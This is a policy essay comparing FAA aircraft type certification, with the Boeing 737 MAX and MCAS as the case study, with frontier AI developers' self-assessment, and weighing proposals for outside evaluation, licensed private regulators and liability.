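# Aircraft Type Certification and AI Developer Self-Assessment: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

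## Aircraft certification, the 737 MAX and AI self-assessment

Type certification is the process by which an aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design before airlines may carry passengers in it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives this approval by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer does most of the work leading up to the certificate, and some of its employees make formal safety judgements on the FAA's behalf.

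Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a superficially similar practice called self-assessment. Before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with limits the company set for itself, and publish a report. No US agency has to approve the outcome.

People compare aircraft certification with AI self-assessment mostly because of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, blamed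 Boeing for the design and the FAA for its oversight. The MAX has since become the standard example of what happens when a company checks its own work. How well the example applies to AI depends on who decided what in each system, and popular accounts of both are imprecise about this.

### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer begins by applying to the FAA. Most of the rules for a large airliner are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers everything from behaviour near a stall to emergency-exit lighting. Near the start of the project, the FAA fixes the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet, normally in the version in force on the date of application. This can take a while because Part 25 does not fit every design. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, some projects need exemptions, special conditions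 (rules written for one novel feature) or findings that another approach is equally safe, and the FAA may want more data from the manufacturer before it settles them. In June 2026, the agency proposed writing the most common of these into Part 25.

For each rule, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a means of compliance, which can be a flight test, a laboratory test, a calculation, an inspection, or a combination of these. The manufacturer's engineers then carry this out and submit the results, which is called showing compliance. Someone acting for the FAA reviews the evidence and makes a finding of compliance, the formal judgement that the design meets the rule. Much of the confusion about Boeing "certifying itself" comes from mixing up these two steps. The manufacturer always shows compliance, and the dispute is over who makes the finding.

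The 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the family, illustrates the pace of certification. Boeing introduced it at the Paris air show in 2017, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), and first flew it in June 2021. By November 2023, Boeing had flown more than 400 of its own test flights, totalling nearly 1,000 hours, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA clears Boeing to start 737 Max 10 certification flights*. The FAA then granted a type inspection authorisation, which it issues once it judges that a design probably meets the requirements. The authorisation allows FAA pilots to take part in the flight tests that count towards certification.

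The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 by issuing an amended type certificate, which extends an existing approval to a changed design. The first 737 approval dates from 1967. According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026), the certificate confirms that the aircraft complies with all applicable design and safety requirements.

Whether an aircraft complies with a rule is sometimes a judgement on which competent people disagree, though for many rules it is more or less a matter of fact. The House committee's account of the 737 MAX's rudder cable describes one such disagreement. Part 25 requires manufacturers to minimise the danger from fragments thrown out when an engine breaks apart, and on the MAX such fragments could have cut the cable that moves the rudder. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to establish compliance without changing the design.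 At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse it. The agency convened an expert panel, which concluded in January 2017 that the proposed method fell below the minimum level of safety. The responsible FAA manager replied that the agency had followed all its rules, orders and procedures, and the finding of compliance stood, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials. Whether or not the decision was a mistake, it was made by FAA managers rather than Boeing employees.

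### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

In many other cases, a Boeing employee decides. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA lets approved companies perform certification functions on its behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Employees who make findings in such a unit are called unit members, though the House committee mostly uses an older term, authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but in this work they are supposed to uphold the interests of the FAA and the flying public.

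In a delegated finding, a Boeing engineer typically designs a component and writes the analysis that shows compliance. A unit member, also at Boeing, then reviews the analysis and finds that the component complies. The FAA supervises the unit and keeps the findings it does not want to delegate. The MAX 7, the smallest version, received its amended type certificate in August 2026. The FAA (2026) reported that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the aircraft's flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors, crew alerting and other novel or safety-critical areas.

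Boeing and the FAA therefore each do part of the certification of Boeing's designs. Whether delegation itself was to blame for the crashes is a separate question. Unit members, Boeing engineers outside the unit, and the FAA itself all made decisions about MCAS, and it takes some care to distinguish them.

### One approval for the design, another for each aircraft

In July 2026, headlines again said that Boeing could "self-certify" its aircraft. In *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Boeing would again take responsibility for certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Aviation blogs used the same language, as in One Mile at a Time's *FAA Now Lets Boeing Self-Certify 737 MAX & 787*. A reader could easily conclude that the FAA had given back the power that led to the crashes.

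The FAA's July decision gave Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates only. A type certificate covers a design, and a production certificate records the FAA's acceptance that a factory can build that design repeatedly. Each aircraft that leaves the factory also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the approved design and is safe to operate. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the decision did not let Boeing approve the design of the MAX 7 or the MAX 10.

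The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. The FAA (2025) restored part of this authority from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This served as a rough experiment, since findings should have differed between the two sets of weeks if Boeing's staff were more lenient than the inspectors. After eight months the FAA reported comparable production quality findings from both, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The FAA did not explain in its announcement how it compared the weeks or how large a difference it could have detected, so the result is encouraging but not very informative.

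Checking each finished 737 MAX against the approved drawings would not have caught the MCAS fault, because the fault was in the design and even an aircraft that conformed perfectly to its type certificate had it. Manufacturing can also introduce faults that are not in the design. In January 2024, a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air because of a mistake at the factory. Since 2019, the FAA had allowed only its own staff to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so a government inspector, not a Boeing employee, had signed for that aircraft.

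### How severe a failure, and how often

The Part 25 rule that matters most for MCAS is paragraph 25.1309, which covers aircraft systems and ties how often a failure may occur to how much harm it would do. FAA guidance sorts failures into classes, each with a target for the average probability per flight hour.

| Class | What the failure does | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, as a rough guide |
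| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins; much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins; the crew may not cope, a few people may die or suffer serious injury | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Catastrophic failures come with a further condition that has nothing to do with arithmetic: no single failure may be enough to cause one.

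One in a billion looks like a number that somebody plucked out of the air, and to a degree somebody did. The reasoning in the guidance starts from the record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from all causes. About a tenth of those came from failures of aircraft systems. The drafters then assumed, and admitted that the figure was arbitrary, that an airliner has around a hundred distinct system failures that could prove catastrophic. They divided the allowance equally among them:

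10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 3 million hours annually. At the target rate, any one of these failures would bring down an aircraft in that fleet about once in 330 years, and all hundred together would do so about once in three years.

Engineers estimate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts and the way they combine, rather than by flying a billion hours to measure it. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that acts on one such sensor goes wrong just as often, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is acceptable for a major failure but a hundred times too frequent for a hazardous one. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, the chance that both go wrong in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets even the catastrophic target. Real analyses are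 more complicated, partly because sensors can share a cause of failure, but the class that engineers assign to a failure still largely determines how much duplication the design needs. That class often depends on what they expect the pilots to do about the failure.

### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and decided it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted the luggage by hand. Boeing therefore had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up.

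The move changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the nose is pitched well up relative to the oncoming air. Engine thrust then tended to push the nose up further, towards a stall. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a certification test, pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules demand a smooth response. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when these did not fix the problem, it turned to software. MCAS was designed to bring the nose down at a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

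The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the front fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. The original version still had some protection against a false reading. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of the *Seattle Times* reported in June 2019 that it also had to detect high g-forces before it would act, and that it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or MAX pilots about this.

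Boeing wanted pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX to need at most Level B training, which they could do on a computer without a simulator. In May 2013 a group of employees met to discuss MCAS, and one of them recorded a concern that emphasizing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to describe the system externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function. They took the plan to a unit member, who agreed to it.

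Boeing has since insisted that it did not hide MCAS, and the committee largely concedes this. MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, and Boeing named it to the FAA many times, in some documents as new. But the minutes show a plan to present the system in the way least likely to attract scrutiny, and someone who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed to it. No senior managers attended the meeting, so it supports only limited conclusions.

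An exchange from May 2014 shows how much a severity class can matter. Boeing was considering a light to warn the crew if MCAS failed to operate. An internal email noted that the failure would be classed as minor with a warning and major without one. Boeing dropped the separate light, and later explained that it had added the function to the existing light for speed trim failures.

In 2015, Boeing engineers and a unit member asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In 2016, they asked about the effect of false angle-of-attack data and whether a pilot could counter MCAS if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues looked into some of these concerns too briefly and dismissed others. No rule required Boeing or the unit member to tell the FAA about the concerns, and neither did.

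#### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

By then Boeing was extending MCAS to deal with handling problems that flight tests had found near a stall at low speed. A low-speed stall does not produce high g-forces, so Boeing removed them as a condition for activating MCAS. The tail surfaces also have less effect at low speed, so Boeing let the software move the stabiliser further, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. One angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a movement four times as large as before, with no second signal required. After a pilot countered the movement with the trim switches, MCAS could reset and move the stabiliser again.

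The programme's senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had told the agency that the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version more accurately than the new one.

Gates had reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis classed a false activation of MCAS as a major failure in ordinary flight and a hazardous one in an extreme manoeuvre. Neither class is catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, and a design that relied on one sensor could pass. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, treat it as a familiar emergency and respond within about four seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board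 pointed out that Boeing had tested this assumption in the simulator by triggering only the nose-down movement. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also have set off a stall warning and several other alerts at the same time.

Boeing's hazard documents recorded that if the pilot took longer than ten seconds to respond, the failure became catastrophic, because the aircraft would gain too much speed to recover. MCAS on one sensor satisfies the rule if pilots respond in four seconds, but if they take ten, it breaks the rule however reliable the sensor is. The classification depended entirely on a guess about reaction time in a cockpit full of alarms, and Boeing had at least one data point against that guess, the 2012 simulator result.

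#### What the FAA knew

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that an international panel had found that Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots, and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had members from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is more measured in the passages the House committee quotes. The panel found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that information reached disconnected groups in fragments, and that the agency's technical staff would not have learned about the system's architecture, its inputs or the limits of its authority from the documents Boeing submitted. The panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed what Boeing proposed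 to do, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

According to the panel, if the technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, the document in which the FAA works through a novel or disputed point. That process would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. In both crashes, the pilots pulled on the column but could not overcome the stabiliser.

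The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the increase to 2.5 degrees, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The claims that Boeing told the FAA and that the FAA did not know can therefore both be true, depending on which part of the FAA one means. The Inspector General also found that Boeing's early briefings had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers did not review it in detail as a result, which was the outcome the employees at the 2013 meeting had hoped for.

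#### The two crashes

The FAA issued the amended type certificate for the first MAX on 8 March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and had the crew switch off electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention that they had switched off the power. The following day another crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off, with 189 people on board.

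The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November told pilots how to respond to such a failure without mentioning MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The crew knew more about such a failure than the pilots on the first flight. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, they used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabiliser back by hand. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

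Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. In a report by its Democratic majority staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, because two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed within five months. That inference is somewhat hasty, because if the engineers who judged MCAS did not know what the final version could do, their finding is little evidence of whether the rules were too weak. It may only mean that nobody applied the rules to the aircraft Boeing built. The design had to meet a demanding standard, and it passed because of a severity class based on a doubtful assumption and incomplete information.

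### How an AI developer judges its own model

An AI developer has no application to file and starts instead with a safety framework, a document in which the company names the dangers it takes most seriously and sets out what it will do as its models approach them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The lists of dangers overlap heavily: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that speeds up AI research with little human involvement. For each danger, the company describes a threshold, usually in words rather than numbers, and promises stronger safeguards for a model that reaches it. Each company can rewrite its framework, and all three have done so.

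Staff then test the model with hard biology questions, simulated networks to break into, and programming or research tasks that would take a person hours. They usually run it inside a harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions, because a model without one can do much less. Some tests involve people. For instance, volunteers may draft a plan with or without the model's help, and experts then grade the plans. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, sometimes get access to test the model before release, on terms they agree with the developer. The developer considers their results but does not have to act on them.

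The company makes this judgement itself. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood at the start of 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The developer normally publishes a report called a system card with the model. It gives the test results and the company's conclusions about risk, and is often well over a hundred pages long.

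Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, shows how a developer judged its own model when its automated tests were inconclusive. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that they no longer helped to rule it out. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Largely on that basis, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and released it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and released stronger models.

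In aviation terms, Anthropic wrote the rule, chose the means of compliance, switched to another when the first stopped working, showed compliance and then made the finding. The 16 employees were not unit members, since nobody outside the company had appointed them and they represented only themselves. Their answer may still have been right. People who work with a model every day are probably as well placed as anyone to judge whether it could replace a junior colleague, and Anthropic was open that its tests no longer worked.

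No American regulator has the job of checking the developer's conclusion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on how they applied it, and the state can seek fines from a company that breaks its own framework. But the law does not require any official to find a model safe before the company releases it.

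## The case for treating AI models like aircraft

The argument from the 737 MAX to AI usually comes in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Boeing judged the safety of its own design while under pressure to sell it.
2. The FAA relied on that judgement.
3. The judgement was wrong, and 346 people died.
4. AI developers judge their own models under similar pressure, with less outside checking than Boeing had.
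5. Somebody outside the company should therefore make the finding.

Examples from both industries support the claim about commercial pressure. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. Salvador also argues that AI developers would have more reason than Boeing to cooperate with their regulator. Boeing seldom needs approval for a new design, so it can risk annoying its regulator, but an AI developer whose best model is out of date within a year would soon need another approval.

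The FAA issued the certificate itself, but its engineers knew only part of how MCAS had changed, so it is too simple to say that the agency relied on Boeing's judgement. An independent inspector with the same partial information would probably have approved the plane too. Moving the finding outside the company helps only if the outside inspector also gets the company's information.

The MAX is also a single case. FAA delegates have made findings on many other airliners, which very rarely crash because of their design. The MAX shows that supervised self-judgement can fail badly, but not that government engineers would fail less often. This gap in the evidence may not matter much for AI, since anyone who thinks a model could help kill thousands of people will want a second opinion even if the developer is usually right.

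### What the argument takes for granted

An outside finding is useful only under certain conditions, which the short version of the argument leaves out. The outsider needs a standard to check the model against, and tests or analysis that can show whether the model meets it. The model people use has to be the one the outsider checked. The outsider has to be competent and have enough access to judge the model. If an approval turns out to be wrong, the harm has to be visible enough for someone to trace it back to the approval.

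Aviation had all of these in 2017, though most of them held only weakly for the MAX. Boeing's evidence depended on a guess about how pilots would react, and Boeing changed the design after the FAA's engineers had formed their view of it. But the crashes exposed the mistake, and investigators could trace it to one sensor and one piece of software.

Some of the best evidence that AI lacks these conditions comes from people who want certification. In a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that his company has had trouble writing a standard even for itself. He writes that when Anthropic fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own list, but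 Congress would find that much harder. This difficulty is part of why Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

Amodei thinks the situation has changed because the dangers are now clear. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and banks. But a danger can be clear long before there is a usable standard for it. Everyone in 1930 knew that aircraft crashed, but it took decades of crashes to work out how often a part might fail.

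Anthropic (2026) addresses the outsider's competence in its proposals for legislation, conceding that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Salvador's doubts are about the standard and the evidence, and they apply directly to the proposal in *Certified Safe*.

### Clark and Hadfield: independent regulators for hire

Clark and Hadfield drew their lessons in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), while the MAX was still grounded. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was at the University of Toronto and also had a post at OpenAI.

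Clark and Hadfield blame delegation, particularly the creation of the ODA programme. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers inside a company, who were paid by the company but reported directly to the agency. Under an ODA, the company selects and manages these people itself. The FAA then supervised them very lightly. They cite the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff working on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 financial year. The FAA's staffing model did not include the office that supervised Boeing, so the agency could not tell whether that office had enough inspectors.

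From this they conclude that companies should not regulate themselves, and that whoever regulates them needs proper government supervision. They propose a market in regulation. A government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each developer has to hire one. The regulators compete on price and ingenuity, and the government tests their results and can revoke their licences. In aviation, they suggest, a manufacturer could have spun off its safety engineers as a separate company under FAA supervision. Those engineers would have had a strong incentive to look for faults in MCAS, and no manager telling them to approve the aircraft quickly.

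That removes one conflict of interest but creates another, because the manufacturer is now a customer who can go elsewhere. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this and give the worst example, credit ratings. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate them. After Standard & Poor's damaged its reputation through errors that forced it to withdraw ratings, it won business back by rating more generously than its competitors.

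Clark and Hadfield's answer is a government willing to revoke licences. This works best where the government can count failures. For example, a regulator would lose its licence if the self-driving cars it oversees crashed too often. Nobody can keep a similar count for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Clark and Hadfield also accept that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may not be enough customers to keep several regulators in business. Frontier AI is close to that situation.

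### Salvador: a type certificate for models

Salvador's proposal follows the FAA much more closely. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would approve each large model in stages, and a board of officials and independent experts would oversee the project. Developers would first have to apply for permission to train any model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, a threshold that no known model had passed when Salvador wrote.

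The application would describe the model's design and training data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also predict how well the model would perform at various points during training, with a margin of error. The developer would test the model at each point and would have to revise the forecast if the results fell outside the margin. If the model were already matching the best in the world a third of the way through training, the board could stop the run.

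While training continued, the agency and the developer would draw up a certification basis and a test plan. The developer would then run the tests and argue that the model met each requirement. The agency would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests without revealing in advance which ones, and decide whether the model met the requirements. A successful developer would receive a document stating where and how it could use the model, and any other use would be illegal.

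Requiring permission to train goes beyond anything in type certification, since Boeing does not need a type certificate to build a prototype. Salvador's main reason for requiring it is the risk of theft. A trained model is essentially a computer file, and whoever copies it has everything the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make, whereas a half-built airliner is no use to a thief. A developer could also start using a new model inside the company as soon as training ended, before any regulator had looked at it.

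Salvador then grades the obstacles as shallow, deep or "blurry", meaning nobody can yet tell which. Detecting a secret training run is shallow, because the data centres are so large. Writing a complete list of requirements is deep, and Salvador calls it perhaps the most threatening problem of all. Showing that a model meets the requirements is also deep, as is stopping a company from secretly using an unapproved model. Salvador offers only a few example requirements, such as a low rate of harmful answers on a published test for social bias. So the most FAA-like proposal has the FAA's gates, boards and documents, but no equivalent of Part 25.

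Salvador's confidence in the FAA comes partly from its record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, at more than ten million flights a year. That record predates January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. It is also a poor measure of certification. It leaves out everyone who died in the two MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the design.

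Miles Brundage and colleagues also use aviation as a comparison in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They want outside auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. These auditors would have less to establish than a regulator issuing a type certificate, because they could confirm that a company ran the tests it described and got the results it published without having to find that the model is safe.

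### Anthropic's version

Amodei wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. He argues that frontier models should have to undergo testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. The testing would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects could do the evaluation. The second option is roughly Clark and Hadfield's scheme. Amodei considers aircraft the best analogy "at least at the current stage", but he thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. They might then need stricter rules than the FAA's.

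Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay in June 2026, turns this into a legislative proposal. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to publish a safety framework, a system card for every significant new model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models, and publish any disagreement. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

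These duties would be a considerable advance on self-assessment, but the result looks less like the FAA than Amodei's essay suggests.

| | FAA type certification | Salvador's schematic | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | The FAA | The regulator | The developer, for four risks named in law |
| Who judges the product | The FAA or a unit member | The regulator | The developer, then an independent evaluator |
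| If nobody has decided yet | No passengers | No release | The developer may release |
| If the agency's own experts think the product unsafe | The FAA can refuse the certificate | The regulator can refuse approval | Under one option, the agency cannot act on that view |

Type certification puts the burden on the manufacturer, which has to wait for a finding that its design complies. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer can go ahead unless somebody identifies a violation. The evaluator's published review covers the latest risk report, so a developer could release a new model between reviews.

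The framework leaves open how the government should stop a dangerous model. In one design, an agency could act on four kinds of violation: the company did not publish the required reports or evaluations, the evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court. Another option, called "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from seeking any remedy based on its own assessment of risk.

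Suppose that government scientists test a new model and conclude that anyone with a little patience can get past its safeguards against biological weapons. The developer disagrees, and so does a well-qualified evaluator who had plenty of time. Under cabined discretion, the agency would have no grounds to act. The FAA specialists who objected to the MAX's rudder cable also lost their argument, but their agency could have sided with them.

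There is a respectable reason for such a limit. FAA officials have wide discretion, but Part 25 sets out what they may demand. An AI regulator without an equivalent could block almost any model by declaring it too risky, and Amodei worries about political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The limit in effect makes up for the missing standard by tying the agency to somebody else's judgement. Clark and Hadfield describe a discouraging precedent. In 2006 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more power over credit-rating agencies, but prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two years later the ratings of mortgage securities collapsed.

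Anthropic does not insist on this option. It would also like the government to develop the ability to evaluate models itself, perhaps eventually replacing private evaluators. If a government test counted as the independent evaluation, the limit would matter much less.

#### Whose interests the rules serve

These rules would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. Amodei promises the proposals "substantial financial backing", so Anthropic is spending money to shape its own regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Salvador raises a milder concern that approval schemes in general tend to favour large, established producers, who know the process and can afford it.

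This charge is only partly true of the framework, whose thresholds exempt small companies. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, and Congress could override state laws on catastrophic risk only if its own were at least as strict as the strictest measures Anthropic proposes. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite. The critics have a stronger case when they object that the developer would still write its own safety framework and could release a model without waiting for permission.

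### Brokers, reactors and courts

Some people prefer precedents other than aviation because they doubt that a government agency could keep up. Salvador reports that about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with 9% of Americans with doctorates in general. In 2019, Patrick Shanahan, then acting defence secretary, said of technical staff, "We really get out-recruited."

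One answer is a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and oversees its work. An AI version could pay salaries closer to the industry's and change its rules faster than Congress can. But FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can dominate it. In an AI body with five or six important members, each would supervise its closest rivals, and any two could probably block a rule they disliked.

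The nuclear industry offers a different model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one and reports the results in confidence. The operators had a strong motive, since they expected another accident at any plant to turn the public against all of them. AI developers may come to feel the same way. However, most electricity companies then served separate regions and lost nothing by sharing their methods, whereas AI developers guard theirs closely. The nuclear inspectors also work alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

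Licensed private verifiers have a more hopeful precedent in medical devices. Clark and Hadfield describe a scheme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one private audit of a manufacturer's quality management, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Verifiers of frontier AI lack the agreed international standard and the thousands of potential customers that these auditors had. Another objection, from Salvador, is that repeating a developer's tests requires access to the model itself, and a small private firm is poorly placed to protect a model that foreign governments want to steal.

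Liability law avoids many of these difficulties because nobody has to write a full standard in advance. A court can wait until something has gone wrong and then decide who should pay. Salvador doubts that this is enough. Victims would struggle to prove negligence in a system that its own makers barely understand, and a company that followed normal industry practice might escape liability even if that practice was poor. The damages from a true catastrophe could also exceed everything the company owned, which weakens the threat of liability for the worst accidents. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil recognises the problems of proof and bankruptcy, but still wants to put an amended form of liability at the centre of AI regulation. Certification and liability can coexist, as they do in aviation. The MAX's type certificate did not protect Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle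 a criminal charge that it had defrauded the FAA over the aircraft.

### Weaker than Boeing, or falsely reassuring

The differences between aircraft and AI can support opposite conclusions. On one view, they make AI self-assessment look even worse than Boeing's, so if Boeing's arrangement was not good enough, the AI developers' arrangement cannot be either. Boeing's unit members are at least supposed to act for the FAA, and Boeing cannot rewrite Part 25, whereas the staff who test an AI model answer only to an employer that sets its own thresholds.

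On the other view, the same differences are a reason not to issue certificates. An inspector can sign a certificate without a settled standard or a reliable test, and the public may well assume it means the same as one from the FAA. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can miss something important while creating "an illusion of safety assurance". Credit ratings are an extreme example. American regulators began relying on them in the 1930s and later wrote them into the rules for banks, insurers and pension funds. In 2008, whole classes of securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Even then, regulators found it hard to stop using the ratings because so many rules depended on them.

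The two views are compatible, since one is about how far to trust the developer and the other about how far to trust the certificate. In practice, they conflict over what the outsider should certify. If outsiders refuse to certify anything until the science improves, the developer's word may be the only finding available in the meantime. But an outsider can do useful work without declaring a model safe. Two of the violations on Anthropic's list, a biased or unqualified evaluator and too little time or access, can be identified without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. For example, an agency could delay a release because the evaluator had only three days with the model, without claiming to know what more time would have revealed.

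## Settled airworthiness standards and developer-written thresholds

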